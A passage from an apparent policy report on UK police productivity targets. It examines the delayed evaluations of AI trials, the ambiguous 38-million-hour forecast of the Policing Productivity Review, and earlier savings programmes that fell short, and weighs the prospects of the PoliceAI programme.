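Departments have also expanded their use of AI before publishing the evidence. In April 2025, the benefits department gave all its staff a free, more limited version of Copilot, nine months before it published its evaluation of the paid version. This was defensible because the free version had no licence fee and the trial had been popular, but the evaluation could have influenced the decision only if managers saw the results early.

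Evaluations of short trials have taken a long time to appear. The cross-government findings came out five months after the trial ended, the business department's after eight months and the benefits department's after ten. The business department also ran a trial of Redbox, a language-model tool it had built for itself, which ended in March 2025. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) came out 18 months later, on 28 September 2026, published by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, a larger department that had replaced the original one.

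With similar delays, results from the 2026-27 police pilots of digital-evidence tools would be published between August 2027 and September 2028 (this reference's calculation). Most forces would need to have the tools by then for the government to meet its deadline. Long delays also make results less useful, because suppliers replace the underlying models every few months. The Copilot that civil servants tested in late 2024 was much less capable than the one they have now.

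PoliceAI could avoid most of these problems at little cost. It could ask officers to record in a diary whether they used the output and whether they would otherwise have done the task, the two questions that cut the business department's apparent saving by more than half. It could also allocate licences at random, as HMRC did. A force that starts with 100 licences for 1,000 detectives has to choose who gets them anyway, and if it draws lots, the other 900 become a comparison group.

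## Earlier forecasts of police time savings and what became of them

In October 2023 the *Policing Productivity Review* forecast that forces in England and Wales could free 38 million hours, more than six times what ministers now expect from AI. Police chiefs had set up the review team at the Home Secretary's request. Over a year, the team visited every force and made 26 recommendations on matters from sick leave to software. Two years after the forecast, nobody could say how many of the 38 million hours forces had freed.

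### One year or five

It was unclear whether the forecast saving was an annual figure or a five-year total. In the foreword, the team expected to save "about 38 million hours of police time over the coming 5 years". It called this the equivalent of "another police officer uplift", referring to the 20,000 officers the government had just finished recruiting. In April 2024, ministers put the saving at 38 million hours "every year" in their foreword to the UK government's response, *Improving Police Productivity*, though officials wrote "per year within five years" in the main text. In November 2025, the National Audit Office returned to 38 million hours "over five years".

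If forces free 38 million hours in a single year, and an officer works 1,900 hours a year, the saving equals the work of 20,000 officers. If they free 38 million hours in total over five years, the saving is 7.6 million hours a year, or the work of 4,000 officers (this reference's calculations).

The 38 million hours is a yearly total, which forces would need five years to reach. An appendix to the review adds up 11 savings, each calculated for one year, to get 37,708,843 hours. For example, the review team thought forces could release 2,415 officers from control rooms. The team multiplied that number by 1,768, the hours an officer works in a year under a Home Office formula, to get 4,269,720 hours.

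The government's phrase "per year within five years" was right, and the auditors repeated the foreword's misleading wording. If the savings had grown steadily to 38 million hours a year, forces would have freed about 114 million hours over the five years (this reference's calculation).

The same confusion affects the team's final forecast, from September 2024. Jacques reported it as 60 million hours over five years, equal to 30,000 officers and staff. Those numbers agree only if forces save 60 million hours every year, at 2,000 hours a person. Spread over five years, the saving would equal 6,000 people (this reference's calculation), so the team probably meant a yearly total again. Jones also left out "per year" when she described the six million hours in June 2026.

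### What the 38 million hours consisted of

Technology accounted for less than half of the forecast. The table groups the 11 savings by what police forces would have had to do to achieve them. The grouping and percentages are this report's own.

| Source of the saving | Hours a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copying 64 technology projects in every force | 15.0 million | 40% |
| Moving officers out of support posts and control rooms | 9.4 million | 25% |
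| Reducing sickness absence and limited duties | 6.6 million | 18% |
| Using the cheapest methods for burglary and antisocial behaviour | 3.4 million | 9% |
| Changing the rules on mental health calls, crime recording and case files, and redacting text with software | 3.3 million | 9% |

The second row is hardly a time saving. If an officer leaves a human resources post, someone else has to do the job, and the work takes just as long. The team acknowledged that forces would need to hire civilians for the support posts. The change is still worth making because the team put the yearly cost of a mid-grade civilian at about £36,505, compared with £52,548 for a constable.

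The estimate of 3.4 million hours gained from officers on limited duties, whose health keeps them from some police work, is also too high. The team counted every hour of 1,900 such officers as a gain, even though many of them already work full hours at a desk. Elsewhere in the review, the team praised forces that had assigned these officers to investigate crimes by phone and video.

Only one of the estimates for rule changes comes with results from a force that had already made the change. The team thought police could save up to 1.6 million hours a year by leaving more mental health calls to the health service. Humberside Police, which devised the policy, saved a little over 1,100 officer hours a month. If every force saved that much, the total would be about 570,000 hours a year, roughly a third of the forecast (this reference's calculation). Larger forces would presumably save more, so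 the actual total might be closer to the team's estimate.

The team also described some of these forecasts as though they had come true. It wrote in the foreword that changes already agreed on mental health calls and crime recording "are freeing up over one million hours". But forces had been using the new recording rules only since the spring, and the team expected them to save at most 433,000 hours.

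### The 64 projects

The 15 million hours for technology is the estimated 347,656 hours a year that 64 local projects saved, multiplied by 43, the number of forces. The projects also saved an estimated £8.2 million a year.

The original count is less than 1% of the 38 million hours. It is about 6% of the six million that ministers now promise, so the AI programme must save 17 times as much as all 64 projects did (this reference's calculations). An increase that large is not impossible, because many of the projects ran in a single force and the software has improved since.

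Even the 347,656 hours may be too high, judging by the examples in the same chapter. Lancashire Constabulary spent £864,000 on process automation, mostly to remove duplicate records, and reported savings of £2 million and "over 100 officers" in a year. But at the review's cost per constable, £2 million pays for only about 38 constables. The force also said the software had done 34 years of manual work in nine months, which is the work of about 45 people. If this project was one of the 64, it alone could account for between a fifth and a half of the total. The figures of 38 and 45 and the share of the total are this reference's calculations.

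The *Policing Productivity Review* also says that text redaction in Bedfordshire could save 18,900 officer hours a year. The force had forecast a saving of 9,525.6 hours for officers and civilian staff together.

### The money that lasted one year

The Conservative government adopted the forecast as a goal. It announced a Centre for Police Productivity, to open in the College of Policing in autumn 2024 with a ring-fenced budget. The centre was to oversee delivery of the 38 million hours, make forces report their savings and evaluate progress. Ministers also promised £234 million over four years for technology, which officials expected to bring £500 million in benefits over the same period.

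Labour won the general election that July, and the Treasury withdrew the money from 2025-26 onwards. Police programmes had received £55.5 million by then, so they lost £178.5 million (this reference's calculation). That is more than the £141 million package the Home Office announced in January 2026. The new package is also smaller per year, at £47 million compared with £58.5 million under the earlier plan.

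The Home Office told the National Audit Office that the 2024 response reflected the previous government's views and that it now had other priorities. The department had carried out parts of the review but had not tracked overall progress, and the auditors concluded that the potential benefits "have not yet been realised".

Two changes must have saved forces some time, but no one has added up the hours. All forces were adopting the Humberside policy on mental health calls by the time the review came out. The team also wanted every force to have redaction technology by September 2024, and a year later most had automated text redaction or planned to get it.

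One of the larger items can be checked against published workforce figures. The review team expected 2,886 officers to leave business support posts. According to the auditors' figures, forces had 8,480 officers in support functions in March 2023, before the review, and 8,556 two years later (totals calculated for this reference). The auditors may define these posts more broadly than the review team did, but nothing in their figures suggests that the officers moved.

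Ministers are now promising some of the same hours again. In 2024, the UK government listed video and audio redaction, process automation, automated sorting of 101 calls and facial recognition among the technologies it would fund. All four are in the January 2026 plan. A force that starts using redaction software in 2027 will free hours that ministers first promised in 2024, and a future minister could credit them to the new programme without mentioning the earlier one.

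### The Police Transformation Programme

The Police Transformation Programme, which was older and much more expensive, also fell far short of its early target. It began in 2015-16 and cost the Home Office £373 million over five years. It was meant to change how forces used technology and responded to major threats, and officials expected it to save cash and free officers for frontline work.

By 2019-20 the Home Office had reported benefits of £112 million, against a target of £413 million. That is 27% of the target and about 30p for each pound spent (this reference's calculations). Judging the programme at that date is a little unfair, because new technology often costs money before it saves any, and officials had forecast £2.9 billion of benefits by 2027-28. But the department does not know whether it will achieve those benefits, because it evaluated individual projects and never combined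 the results.

The National Audit Office describes several other savings targets from the same decade. Most were for money, which should be easier to trace than time because invoices and budgets record it.

| Programme | Target or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Police procurement, from 2015 | £350 million | Home Office reported £273 million in 2018 |
| Police Transformation Programme | £413 million by 2019-20 | £112 million |
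| Efficiency savings for 2020-21 | £120 million | Home Office had evidence for £25 million |
| Efficiency savings by 2024-25 | £100 million | Home Office reported success but could not give details |
| *Policing Productivity Review*, 2023 | 38 million hours a year | Not tracked |
| Technology package, 2024 | £500 million over four years | Treasury withdrew the funding after one year |

The procurement programme came closest, probably because forces could compare the price of a car or a uniform before and after. The two later efficiency targets were largely assumptions that officials built into police budgets. A force that balances its books on a smaller grant has technically met such a target, even if it did so by leaving jobs vacant rather than by becoming more efficient.

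### Why nobody could check

Police leaders have known for decades that they lack the data to judge such programmes. In 1990, a national review of operational policing called for standard data to compare forces, and anticipated linked computer systems for police, courts and prisons. The 2023 team quoted the review at length and said its findings still felt contemporary.

The National Audit Office found in 2015 and 2018 that the Home Office had little data on police productivity. By late 2025 the department still had no agreed definition of productivity and no standard way to measure it. Productivity is the amount of output per unit of input. A car factory can measure it by dividing the number of cars made by the hours worked, but police work has no such obvious output. Arrests and patrols have no market price, and a prevented burglary leaves no record. Counting case files would be misleading,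 because a detective who rushes six poor files to prosecutors has not done more than a colleague who sends five good ones.

Counting saved hours requires a record of how long the task took before. The best national source is the survey in which officers and staff logged their time for one week in February 2023. The review team wanted to repeat it every six months. Ministers agreed in 2024 to run it again, though less often, because filling it in takes up police time. At the end of 2025 the Home Office had still not committed to regular surveys.

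Comparing police time before and after PoliceAI would require a second survey. Six million hours is less than 2% of police time, and a busy week of protests could easily obscure a change of that size. The first survey also had no separate category for redaction or disclosure, so the Home Office would need to add both to the form, preferably before most forces have the new tools.

### Better measures, still unfinished

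Officials are working on several measures at once. The Office for National Statistics, which already estimates productivity in health care, is helping the Home Office to define police outputs and find data on them. Its existing measure combines policing with immigration and is based on spending and staff numbers, so it mostly reflects inputs. The ONS hopes to separate policing from immigration, but the new measure would still be a national figure, so it could not show whether a force with AI tools had improved more than one without them.

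The College of Policing is testing an index that would track a force's productivity in preventing crime, responding to it and keeping the public safe. Each force would compare itself with its own past, not with other forces. The index could be useful for PoliceAI if forces set the baseline year before a rollout. Even then, the index alone could not separate the effect of software from that of new recruits or a fall in crime.

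The most relevant work for the six million hours is the College's standard method for counting hours saved, which the Home Office had commissioned by November 2025 as part of a wider framework for tracking the benefits of new technology. A common method could prevent one force from reporting gross savings while another reports net savings, and could stop forces from counting work that nobody would have done by hand. It would help most if it were ready before the digital-evidence pilots end in March 2027.

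In June 2026, the Home Office was still deciding how to monitor PoliceAI. Ministers have never given a starting date for counting the six million hours. If they count from January 2026, the 26 forces that already had help with redaction software can contribute only their additional savings. If they count all the hours that police AI has ever saved, the total will include savings that PoliceAI did not produce.

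The College hosts PoliceAI for now and is also writing the rules for counting the hours that PoliceAI's tools save, which raises a question about independence. This arrangement makes it easier to build measurement into the pilots, and the College has been fairly frank about weak evidence in the past. But an outside evaluator's estimate of the time saved by a tool would be more convincing than one from staff who have spent three years promoting it.

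The Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned Home Office officials and the head of the College about the audit on 24 November. It published its findings in *Increasing police productivity* (2026) on 28 January, two days after the white paper. In a press notice reproduced by Wired-Gov, the committee said the Home Office "must learn from its past attempts". The government replied in April in HM Treasury's *Government response to the Committee of Public Accounts Session 2024-26* (2026), and the Home Office wrote to the committee again about the report on 30 July.

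### Why this programme might do better

There are good reasons to think the AI programme will not simply repeat this history. Its target is less than a sixth of the 38 million hours and 40% of what the review expected from technology alone. It also requires less of chief constables. Most of the earlier forecast depended on 43 forces changing how they staffed offices, managed sickness and handled particular crimes, whereas PoliceAI can test a tool once and help to pay for it everywhere.

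The current plan is also better timed. Ministers announced the £234 million in the March 2024 budget, four months before they lost the general election. The next general election is not due until 2029, so the current plan, which has already continued through a change of prime minister, could reach its deadline under the government that started it.

The Home Office has also increased its oversight of forces. It has set up a directorate to monitor their performance and more than doubled the permanent staff on its police efficiency programme. The National Audit Office found that forces could ignore earlier national schemes, which the planned power to set mandatory technology standards would address. However, the auditors did not expect any new laws to take effect until the second half of this Parliament, which leaves little time before 2028.

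The 2024 plan also had a centre in the College of Policing, money for several years and a promise to evaluate the results, so these features are not new. Within 18 months, most of the money had gone and the Home Office was not tracking the hours. The six million figure also began much like the review's 15 million, with officials scaling up savings from early projects.

The strongest reason for optimism is that current AI models can read and summarise a case file, which makes it possible to automate far more police work. In 2023 the review team left AI for later study and based its forecast on tools such as software that merges duplicate records. PoliceAI will also have its own laboratory and up to ten pilot forces, so it can time tasks before and after a tool is introduced.
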